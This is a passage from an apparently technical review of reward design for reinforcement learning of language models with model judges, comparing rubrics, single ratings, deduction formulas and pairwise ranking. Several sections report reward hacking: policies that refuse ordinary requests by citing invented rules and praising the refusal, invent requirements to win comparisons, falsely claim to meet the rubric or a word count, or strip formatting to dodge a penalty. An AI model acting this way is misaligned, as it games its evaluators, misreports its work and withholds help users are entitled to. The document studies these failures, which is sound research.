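The implicit count did best, and the two judges agreed on the order of the three rewards they both scored. It beat the itemised rubric fairly clearly, but its lead over the direct score is unclear. With GPT-5 as the judge, that lead is 0.06 for flat garments and 0.08 for worn ones, while scores for individual images vary by about 1.6. The implicit method also included a final step that pulled extreme rewards in each group towards the middle, and without it the lead on worn garments fell to 0.03.

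Measures that need no judge don't show which reward is better either. One of them, LPIPS, estimates how different an image looks from a real photograph of the same person in the same garment, so lower is better. The implicit count did better on one standard dataset (0.047 against 0.049), but the direct score did better on the other (0.029 against 0.035).

There is little evidence from human judgements. On 25 sets of eight images, the error count used for testing matched people's favourite image 60% of the time, compared with 30% for a direct score or a rubric. This supports the measure, but Ikezogwo and colleagues left a large human comparison of images from the trained policies to future work.

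### Why the list of errors failed

The explicit list produced a policy no better than the untrained one, even though it seems the most auditable of the four rewards. One group of eight images was meant to show a brown tulle dress with long sleeves. The judge found no errors in an image that left the sleeves out, and gave it a perfect 1.0. It gave an image with the correct sleeves 0.874 because it noticed two small flaws. Its error counts across the eight images ranged from 0 to 17. When the implicit method scored images of the same dress, it gave the four with sleeves between 0.68 and 0.85 and the four without sleeves between 0.20 and 0.37.

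The training records suggest that this example wasn't unusual. Around step 40, the explicit judge found no errors in 24.5% of images and as many as 26 in others. The implicit judge gave each image between 1 and 10 labels, with a median of 5. Each judge scored images from its own policy, so image quality could explain part of the difference. But it probably doesn't explain why the explicit judge found no errors in a quarter of its images, since that judge trained the worse policy.

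Ikezogwo and colleagues blame inconsistent wording, since a judge can report the same flaw once in one image and under three names in another. Their published formula may also be a problem, because it averages the severity weights in each dimension instead of adding them. If an image has one major error of weight 1, adding a minor error of weight 0.1 lowers the average from 1 to 0.55, which would raise the reward. The rewards for the tulle dress fall as the number of errors rises, so the code probably used a total, but the paper gives both versions.

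### Why the rubric did poorly

The itemised rubric did worse than the direct score in every column of the table. For worn garments, Qwen found a clear improvement after training, but GPT-5 found slightly more errors than before. Ikezogwo and colleagues nevertheless write that all the reinforcement learning methods beat the starting model.

The paper argues that a model can't write specific criteria without an ideal answer. In the rubric for the tulle dress, 19 of the 37 criteria were general checks for faults such as ghosting or a corrupted background, and every image passed them. According to the paper, these easy passes inflated the scores of bad images. That can't be the whole explanation, because avoiding a fault adds nothing in the formula above. Even if it did, GRPO would subtract credit that every image in the group received.

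The general checks left fewer criteria to separate the images, and the yes-or-no verdicts didn't measure how serious an error was. An image with a slightly shifted neckline and one with no sleeves could each fail a single criterion and lose the same amount of reward. The signal also weakened as the policy improved. By step 40 the judge was failing only 3% of criteria, so most images must have had similar rewards.

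The experiment had no run with rubrics written from an ideal answer, so it doesn't show that the lack of one caused the trouble. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, rubrics written without a reference answer still helped a good deal, but the judge there used them to give a single rating and could give trivial criteria little weight.

For a group of 12 images, the implicit count takes 12 judge calls and the rubric takes 24, assuming one call per image to write the rubric and another to apply it. A rubric depends only on the two input photographs, so a pipeline could write it once and reuse it for the whole group, which would take 13 calls.

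### Deductions from a price list

In the implicit method, the judge sets the deduction for each error. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the deductions in advance. Its policy, Ling-3.0-Flash, writes small interactive web applications. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code without running it and reports where it falls short of the rubric. Each deduction depends on what kind of requirement the code breaks and how badly.

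| Requirement | Missing | Broken | Minor flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Correct rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Visible output or presentation | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Before any of this applies, the application has to pass three checks. If the output has the wrong format or serious errors in its code, the reward is 0. If the code looks valid but wouldn't run, the reward is 0.1. Otherwise, with p_j as the deduction for requirement j, the reward is

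$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,\Bigl(1 - \min\bigl(\textstyle\sum_j p_j,\ 1-\epsilon\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where ε is a very small number. An application with a missing core feature, a broken rule and a minor visual flaw loses 0.35 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.49, so its reward is 0.61.

The cap on total deductions ensures that every working application scores higher than every broken one. Without it, an application with four missing core features would score −0.12, and the policy could score higher by writing code that didn't run.

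Once deductions reach the cap, further faults don't lower the reward. Three missing core features add up to 1.05, which already exceeds the cap, so a fourth or a tenth makes no difference. A policy that delivers only two of ten requested core features would likewise have to add six more before its reward rose. Jin and colleagues don't divide the deductions by the number of requirements, so a given fault carries the same deduction under any rubric, but an application with many requirements reaches the cap more easily.

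Multiplying penalties instead of subtracting them would avoid the flat region. If each missing core feature cut the remaining credit by 35%, three missing features would leave 27% of the credit and eight would leave 3%. The reward would stay positive, and adding any missing feature would still raise it, though the gain would be tiny when many were missing.

Designers can also limit the credit an answer earns on each dimension, which is called saturation. Suppose one answer scores 1.0 on one dimension and 0.4 on another, while a second answer scores 0.7 on both. Both average 0.7. If credit on each dimension stops at 0.8, the first answer's average drops to 0.6 and the second answer wins. The policy then gains nothing from raising a score above 0.8, but answers that score above 0.8 on every dimension tie with one another.

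Jin and colleagues compared their reward with an all-or-nothing one, which was 1 if an application met every requirement and 0 otherwise. All runs started from the same model, and the scores are pass rates on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of such applications.

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 27.00% |
| Graded deductions | 33.00% |
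| Graded deductions, faulty code always penalised | 37.00% |
| Graded deductions, extra weight on faulty code only in below-average answers | 41.25% |

The policy learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, probably because most groups contained no application that met every requirement. Grading the faults added six points. Gunjal and colleagues had found no benefit from the pitfalls in their medical rubrics, but those were a small addition to ordinary criteria, whereas here the deductions are the only information about quality. The experiment did not include a single overall rating, so it shows that partial credit helps, but not whether a rating would have provided it just as well.

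The largest gain came from also using the judge's findings to weight tokens differently within an answer. Jin and colleagues had the judge quote the code responsible for each fault. When an answer was below average for its group, they gave the quoted code three times the normal weight in the update and related code 1.5 times. When an answer was above average, they gave the code outside those regions a weight of 1.2. The lower result of 37% came from pushing down faulty code even in the better answers.

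A single rating couldn't guide the update like this because it doesn't locate faults. But the method also gives below-average answers more weight relative to above-average ones. If the judge blames 100 of 1,000 tokens directly and 200 more are related, the total weight rises by 30% in a below-average answer and by 14% in an above-average one. A run that spread the same extra weight evenly over each answer would show how much of the gain came from locating the code at fault. The gains were also uneven. The pass rate for tools, one of the six categories, fell from 31.6% to 24.1%.

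### Gates for pages that are too long or too short

The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) combines all these ideas in one formula. OCRia-1 converts images of document pages into text, keeping the tables, chart data and formatting. Its reward has 34 components, 12 of them penalties for faults such as repeated text and split or unfinished tables.

Rangapur and colleagues don't say that any component uses a model as judge. Most components use ordinary code to compare the output with a reference transcription, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. The score for image descriptions may be an exception, since the researchers don't explain how they grade it. Models still influence the reward indirectly, because they wrote about 61% of the reference transcriptions. The case therefore provides evidence about formulas but little about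 judges.

A gate multiplies seven of the content scores when an output is much longer or shorter than the reference, or repeats itself. For an output of n characters and a reference of n*, the factor for excessive length is

$$g = \min\Bigl(1,\ \max\bigl(0,\ \tfrac{4-\rho}{2.5}\bigr)\Bigr), \quad\text{where}\quad \rho = \frac{n}{n^* + 167}$$

The output keeps all its credit until ρ passes 1.5 and has none left once ρ reaches 4.

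If a page has 3,000 characters and the policy writes 7,000, ρ is 2.21 and g is 0.72, so a table score of 0.9 counts as 0.64. A separate length penalty begins at 3,900 characters and reaches its maximum at 6,900. The gate keeps removing content credit until none is left at about 12,700 characters, so the formula has no flat region like the one in the web application reward before that point.

For short outputs, Rangapur and colleagues use only a gate, because a penalty could make an empty page score higher than half a page. This could happen, for example, because their rule is that a component with nothing to compare returns zero. Suppose half a page gets 0.3 in credit and loses 0.4 for being short, for a total of −0.1. If the penalty returns zero for an empty page, that page scores 0, which is higher. A gate can't cause this reversal, because multiplying positive credit by a positive factor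 never makes it negative. With the gate, half of the 3,000-character page keeps 97% of its credit, and even a very short output keeps 30%.

Before training, they tested each component on constructed answers and then adopted the rule about returning zero. In an earlier version, components with nothing to compare returned a middling score, and an empty answer received a quarter of the summed score. Similarly, with a penalty only for leaving a table's code unclosed, an answer that omitted the table would have scored higher than one that cut it short.

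OCRia-1 scored 0.87 on ParseBench, a document-parsing benchmark, against 0.75 for the next-best system. Rangapur and colleagues attribute its performance mainly to the training data, so the result is weak evidence that the reward helped.

Xia and colleagues improved their policies by standardising each dimension's scores within the group. When Rangapur and colleagues standardised every component this way, the policy removed formatting from its output to avoid the formatting penalty, and both the formatting score and the overall score fell. Most penalties are zero for most answers, so standardising turns even a tiny penalty into a large deduction. Rangapur and colleagues have since devised a version that doesn't standardise the penalties, but have tested it only on stored answers. OCRia-1 itself uses weights set by hand, which are automatically reduced for any group of components whose scores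 have stopped varying.

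## Training against a single rating: what the model learns to exploit

OCRia-1's policy was reward hacking when it removed formatting to avoid a penalty. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. To detect it in open-ended tasks, researchers have a stronger judge, called the reference judge, grade the policy's answers during training. If the training reward rises while the reference judge's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

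### A reference judge and the judges trained on it

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. The reference judge scored about 164,000 answers to varied requests, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. These smaller models then judged three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters during up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

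Every judge returned one overall score from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to consider first whether the answer did precisely what the user asked, then its helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They included no criteria specific to the request, so this was close to a rubric-free rating. The reward was the judge's expected rating, calculated from its probabilities for each score. This separates answers more finely than whole numbers do, so a coarse scale probably didn't cause the problems that followed.

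Some judges gave the score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from those judges. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell, and every policy was severely reward hacking by the end of training. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't prevent it either.

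One condition used a rubric. The reference judge wrote criteria for each request, and a non-reasoning judge received these criteria both during its own training and when it was used to train the policies. It still gave a single number, so this was a rubric-guided rating. The table compares this judge with three others. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how closely two raters' scores match, multiplied by 100.

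| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubric | 89.7 | Reward hacking, as without the rubric |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking, as without reasoning |

The rubric made the judge agree slightly more with gpt-oss-120b on stored answers but did not protect it from exploitation during training. Its agreement was even marginally higher than that of the reasoning judge whose policies kept improving, so a team choosing between these two judges by agreement would not have foreseen the difference in training results.

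### When the reference judge is deceived too

For policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, by contrast, scores from gpt-oss-120b climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B and found that its high scores did not reflect good answers. The policy had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and add remarks praising the refusal.

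The reference judge accepted the invented rules as real and gave such answers high marks, even though it was already under instructions to treat answers written to win a high score as very poor. Adding a description of this trick to the instructions didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put this small model above Gemini 2.5. On the harder technical prompts the figure was 39%, and the two policies trained from Qwen models did less well on the benchmark.

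Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective by the reference judge's standard. But the user who asked for an essay got a refusal, so by any ordinary standard a high reward didn't mean a good response here either. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, probably failed to detect this because the small judges had learned from its reasoning. They may have copied its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit them could exploit it too. When judges learned to reason without imitating gpt-oss-120b, the policies trained against them exploited only those judges.

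A reference judge's scores are weak evidence of quality if it shares the training judge's mistakes. This caveat applies to many comparisons between single ratings and itemised rewards, because a language model gives the final score.

### How an overall comparison dilutes each criterion

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that part of the problem is asking the judge for one overall rating. In their method, the judge considers one criterion at a time, with new criteria added during training, and ranks the policy's answers against each other instead of giving each an absolute score.

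The argument for the first change considers two answers to the same prompt. Let Δ_m be the difference in their quality on criterion m, such as originality. If a judge compares them on that criterion alone, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that it prefers the first answer as

$$p_{\text{one}} = \sigma(\beta\Delta_m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

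where β measures how sensitive the judge is to a difference in quality. An overall comparison combines all K criteria with weights α that add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{all}} = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\alpha_m\Delta_m + Z)\bigr)$$

Z is the weighted sum of the differences on the other criteria. A large enough Z can make the judge prefer the less original answer.

Fisher information measures how much one verdict reveals about Δ_m. For a verdict with two possible outcomes, it is the squared rate at which the probability p changes with Δ_m, divided by p(1 − p). The slope of σ is p(1 − p), so the rate of change is βp(1 − p) for the single-criterion comparison and α_m times that expression for the overall one. This gives

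$$I_{\text{one}} = \beta^2 p_{\text{one}}(1-p_{\text{one}}), \qquad I_{\text{all}} = \beta^2\alpha_m^2\, p_{\text{all}}(1-p_{\text{all}})$$

When both comparisons are close to even, the probabilities cancel and the ratio I_all / I_one is α_m². If all K criteria have equal weight, α_m is 1/K and the ratio is 1/K². With 13 such criteria, an overall verdict gives 1/169 as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone.

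The result assumes that the judge is equally sensitive in both kinds of comparison, that its weights are fixed, and that the other differences, Z, are known. The last assumption favours the overall comparison, because in practice the verdict doesn't identify which criterion decided it. The ratio changes if the probabilities are not close to even, but with both between 10% and 90%, it stays between 0.36 and 2.8 times 1/K².

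The factor of 1/K² applies to the information a verdict gives about one criterion, but designers mostly want to know which answer is better overall. Under the same assumptions, an overall comparison gives β²/4 of information about the average difference across the criteria. Separate comparisons on all K criteria give Kβ²/4 if their errors are independent. That is K times as much information from K times as many verdicts, so itemising has no advantage per verdict for judging overall quality.

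Adding the separate verdicts into one reward also hides which criterion changed the total. The method partly avoids this by giving the newest criterion half the weight and dividing the other half equally among the earlier ones. With all 13 criteria in use, the newest one accounts for half the reward, instead of the thirteenth it would have under equal weights.

### Which change helped

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The policy wrote eight stories per prompt, and each story's reward on a criterion was the proportion of the other seven that it beat. The first criterion was how well the story followed the prompt, and the researchers added another every 100 steps.

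When the reward was an absolute score from a judge that saw the whole rubric at once, in effect a rubric-guided rating, the training reward rose steadily almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the untrained model showed no consistent improvement. Its stories became more repetitive, and some had stray non-English characters in the text. Over five training runs, its win rate on FictionBench, a story-writing benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, levelled off between 55% and 65%, while the full method reached about 75% by step 1,300.

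The following runs help separate the two changes. Both win rates are against the untrained model, which has an Elo (a chess-style rating) of 1,000.

| Reward | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing win rate | Creative Writing Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, absolute score | 57.5% | 61.1% | 1,210 |
| Whole rubric, ranking | 69.6% | 68.2% | 1,195 |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | 1,357 |
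| Criteria added gradually, ranking | 73.9% | 69.3% | 1,577 |

Ranking raised the win rate by 12 to 18 points on FictionBench and 7 to 8 on Creative Writing, whereas adding the criteria gradually changed it by between −2 and +4 points. The gradual rubric looks more helpful in the Elo ratings, but they are hard to trust here. In a further run with the criteria in a random order, the policy had an Elo of 1,638, higher than any in the table, but beat the untrained model only 51.4% of the time.

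These runs give little support to the dilution argument. Weighting all criteria equally, instead of giving the newest one extra weight, lowered the FictionBench win rate only from 73.9% to 72.1%. No run introduced all 13 criteria at the start and judged each one separately, so the experiment can't distinguish the benefit of separate verdicts from the benefit of a reward that keeps changing.

Three human annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and also preferred the full method's, choosing them over the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than another judge's score, but the annotators didn't compare the full method with the alternatives, so their choices aren't evidence for either change.

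Motwani and colleagues trained a model on health questions from HealthBench with 13 general criteria, such as factual correctness and recognising an emergency, and added one every 50 steps. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model on the full benchmark and on a subset whose criteria several physicians had confirmed.

| Reward | Full benchmark | Confirmed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, absolute score | +8.3% | +7.5% |
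| Rubric specific to each question | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Criteria added gradually, ranking | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Adding the criteria gradually produced most of the gain, and ranking contributed only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably give an absolute score for something checkable, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but not for whether a plot is compelling. The results fit this explanation, although the health experiment didn't test ranking with the whole rubric, which might also have done well.

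### Ranking answers against each other

*QUEST* (2026), which describes the training of research agents, reports that absolute scores bunched near the top of the scale. When a judge scored each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, the total was close to 1 in about half of cases. When each report was instead compared with one from a stronger model, the policy nearly always lost and the scores fell towards zero.

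Ranking a policy's answers against each other avoids both problems, since the opponents improve with the policy and the average win rate is always one half. However, it can give equally good answers different scores. If eight stories are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.19, more than half the 0.33 produced by a perfect ranking of eight stories that differ in quality.

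Ranking also takes many more verdicts than rating. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so comparing each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 verdicts, whereas rating each answer once takes eight.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared absolute and relative rewards for a policy that searches the web and writes research reports. They used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge throughout and reported scores on Deep Research Bench, where the untrained policy scored 32.1.

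| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Separate rubric scores, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Separate rubric scores, standardised first | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Share of pairwise comparisons won | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best tournament setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

With one overall score, the policy lost everything it had gained. Itemised scores did better, and once standardised they eventually matched pairwise ranking without comparing answers directly. This is the clearest result here in favour of itemising, but it isn't stable. With a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the itemised reward led by only 0.1 points after two passes.

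In the tournaments, answers competed in small groups and the winners advanced. Yang and colleagues tried ten settings, and the table shows the best result after each pass. The scores after the first pass ranged from 41.2 to 52.3 and didn't rise steadily with the number of tournaments, so chance probably accounts for several points. The same model judged answers in both training and testing.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of ranking more cleanly in *MatrixReward*. They trained Qwen3-8B with either absolute scores or win rates, keeping the criteria and the formula for combining them the same. Win rates raised the average over four benchmarks from 57.9 to 63.0. Most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose by 13 points, compared with less than 2 on WildBench and WritingBench. AlpacaEval compares answers in pairs, and the training judge again graded the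 tests, so the policy may have learned what this judge prefers in a comparison.

Asking about all the criteria in one request per pair, rather than one request per criterion, lowered the average by only 0.8 points, so ranking mattered more than separate requests in this experiment. The formula also mattered. With win rates, a plain weighted sum averaged 59.8, about three points less than Shen and colleagues' own formula, which gives a higher reward to answers that are close to the best result on every criterion and far from the worst.

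Ranking doesn't stop deception, however. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy learned to add invented requirements to the user's request, which its own answer met and the competing answer didn't. On Arena-Hard-V2 it scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where the policy trained on absolute scores did far worse.

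### Would separate criteria have resisted?

Liu and colleagues never used a sum of separate verdicts as the reward, so their study doesn't show whether itemising would have prevented the deception. It does show that giving the judge a rubric isn't enough to prevent it, even though rubric-guided ratings trained the best policies in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments. Testing itemising would mean keeping the same rubrics and judge, but having the judge give a verdict on each criterion and combining the verdicts with a fixed formula.

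Separate verdicts might help because an excuse is less likely to sway the answer to a narrow question. A judge may accept that refusing to write an essay was appropriate, yet still answer "no" when asked whether the response contains an essay. But each request would include the same misleading text, so a judge that accepts an invented rule could excuse the missing essay every time. Judges also make mistakes on single checks, which a policy can learn to exploit.

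Motwani and colleagues trained policies on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. To counter this over-optimisation, their method adds a criterion every 100 steps. A conventional itemised reward with fixed weights keeps the same target throughout training.

Itemising has a clearer advantage where ordinary code can check a criterion. A program that counts words gives the same result whatever an answer claims about itself, and a fixed formula can include that result in the reward. Code can't measure whether a story is moving or whether medical advice is sound, so those criteria still depend on a judge that the policy may learn to persuade.

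## Training against item-by-item checks: what the model learns to exploit

An itemised reward can rise while the answers get worse, either because the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet or because the rubric leaves out something important. The second can happen even when every verdict is right. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

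### One judge in training, three to check it

Mahmoud and colleagues worked at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had run the earlier medical and science experiments. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 scientific questions, each with its own weighted rubric. The judge marked all of a question's criteria as met or unmet in a single call, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each subject they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b.

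Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference judges. They graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics, instructions and formula as the training judge, but their grades were not used in training. Any gap between the training reward and the reference reward therefore came from differences between the judges.

On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 92.1% of verdicts in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors came from grading too generously. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts gave credit where the reference judges did not.

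To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked only at new credit. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums cover every criterion for every test question, and w_k is the criterion's weight. N_k is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at the current checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and J_k is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. If three newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the reference judges all reject only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

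| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

With the weak judge, the medical training reward kept rising, but the reference reward climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem, and their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

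The rate could rise partly because real improvements run out, leaving mistakes as a larger share of new credit. HealthBench gives firmer evidence that quality fell, because neither the training judge nor the reference judges graded it. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then dropped to 27.7% over the last 250 steps, still above its starting score. By these figures it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper gives a quarter. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

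GPT-4o mini was also the main judge in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, so poor verdicts may be why the itemised sum came second there.

The results for the strong judge are harder to interpret because some of the 15% to 28% may be the reference judges' own errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all five judges with medical and scientific experts on another set of answers. On a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, the strong judge and the three reference judges all scored about 80 out of 100, while GPT-4o mini scored about 75. So when the strong judge and the reference judges disagree, the reference judges aren't clearly right.

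### Three mistakes that judges repeat

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and none of the three reference judges did. GPT-5.4 described the error in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. One medical criterion shows how the main types differ. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

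In 36.0% of the cases, the judge gave full credit for a compound criterion that the answer only half met. For example, an answer might explain that plasma increases more than red cells but never mention dilution. In another 34.6%, the judge treated implied content as stated. An answer might say only that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge might credit it with the explanation too. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, where the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim, such as one that notes only that blood volume changes in pregnancy.

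The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of both judges' mistakes, and the shares barely changed during training. The most common type, at 32.9%, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Splitting such criteria might help, because an answer that met half would then earn half the credit, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. Judging each criterion in a separate call would probably help less, because it changed the judges' agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points on the experts' medical answers.

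### Deciding when to stop

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy. Their self-internalization gap measures how much the policy's output changes when it is given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric. If o is an answer, x the question, C the rubric and ℓ the average log-probability per token, the gap is

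$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\bigl[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\bigr]$$

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable with the rubric that shaped them. If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap nearer zero means the policy now writes more like it does with the rubric, even when it isn't given the rubric.

This works only if the answers written with the rubric visible are good and remain good during training. In the weak-judge medical run, the reference judges scored these answers 0.75 before training and about 0.82 at the end, more than double the best score the policy reached without the rubric.

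In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no useful indication of when to stop. The benefit of using the gap was small, however: across the three policy sizes, stopping at its peak lost at most 0.13% of reference reward, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because answers written to the rubric serve as its ideal.

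### Correct checks, worse answers

A better judge doesn't help with anything the rubric leaves out. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model. The three reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

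| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the weighted share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

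The rubric-free judges had no question-specific rubric, but they weren't neutral. Their instructions named the qualities in the table and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The correctness scale also counted errors, so a long answer could score lower than a short one even if each of its claims was just as likely to be true. This may explain some of the fall in correctness. As the policy met more of the "include" criteria, its answers made more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed.

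The conflict was also milder on HealthBench questions, where the trained policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The physicians' rubrics for HealthBench gave 22.5% of the weight to avoiding faults. Judges using those rubrics agreed with judges using no rubric on 58.5% of the questions where both had a preference, compared with 27.8% for judges using the kind of rubric used in training.

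A stronger training judge reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one. Each setting had only one training run, and none of the runs added more penalties to the rubric, so the experiment doesn't show that adding them would fix the problem. The weighted sum may also be partly responsible, and a later experiment on clinical advice examines that possibility.

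### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A policy can also exploit a judge by telling it that the answer is correct. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, reports this behaviour in a comparison of two ways to prepare small models for training on an itemised reward. Both used a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. With ordinary imitation, the policy copied the teacher's complete answers. With on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

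Both policies were then trained on scientific questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a search for key phrases found references to the rubric, or assurances about the answer's own correctness, structure or length, in 75.2% of answers from the policy prepared by imitation and 1.7% of answers from the other policy.

One question asked for a long derivation in statistical physics. The policy first trained by imitation described the steps without carrying them out, claimed its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended by declaring that it met the rubric. The judge gave it a perfect 1.0. The other policy wrote out the formula and the constraint on it, and scored 0.648. If both answers had been in the same group, GRPO would have favoured the first.

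Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone. The average score of the policy prepared by imitation fell from 0.830 to 0.404, an average drop of 0.57 per flagged answer. The other policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the judge regraded too few of its answers to show how much the stricter instructions would lower the score of an honest answer.

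These claims resemble those of Liu and colleagues' policy, which got a higher overall rating by praising its own refusals. Judging each criterion separately therefore doesn't stop a judge from accepting an answer's claims about itself. The habit may have started with the teacher, which could see the rubric when it wrote its answers, and reinforcement learning may then have made it more common because it increased the reward.

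### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where the judge marks a criterion as met although the required information or action is absent. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

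Fan and Yoon tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and asked GPT-5.5 to delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving general statements in place. As a control, it deleted general statements instead and kept the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
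|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

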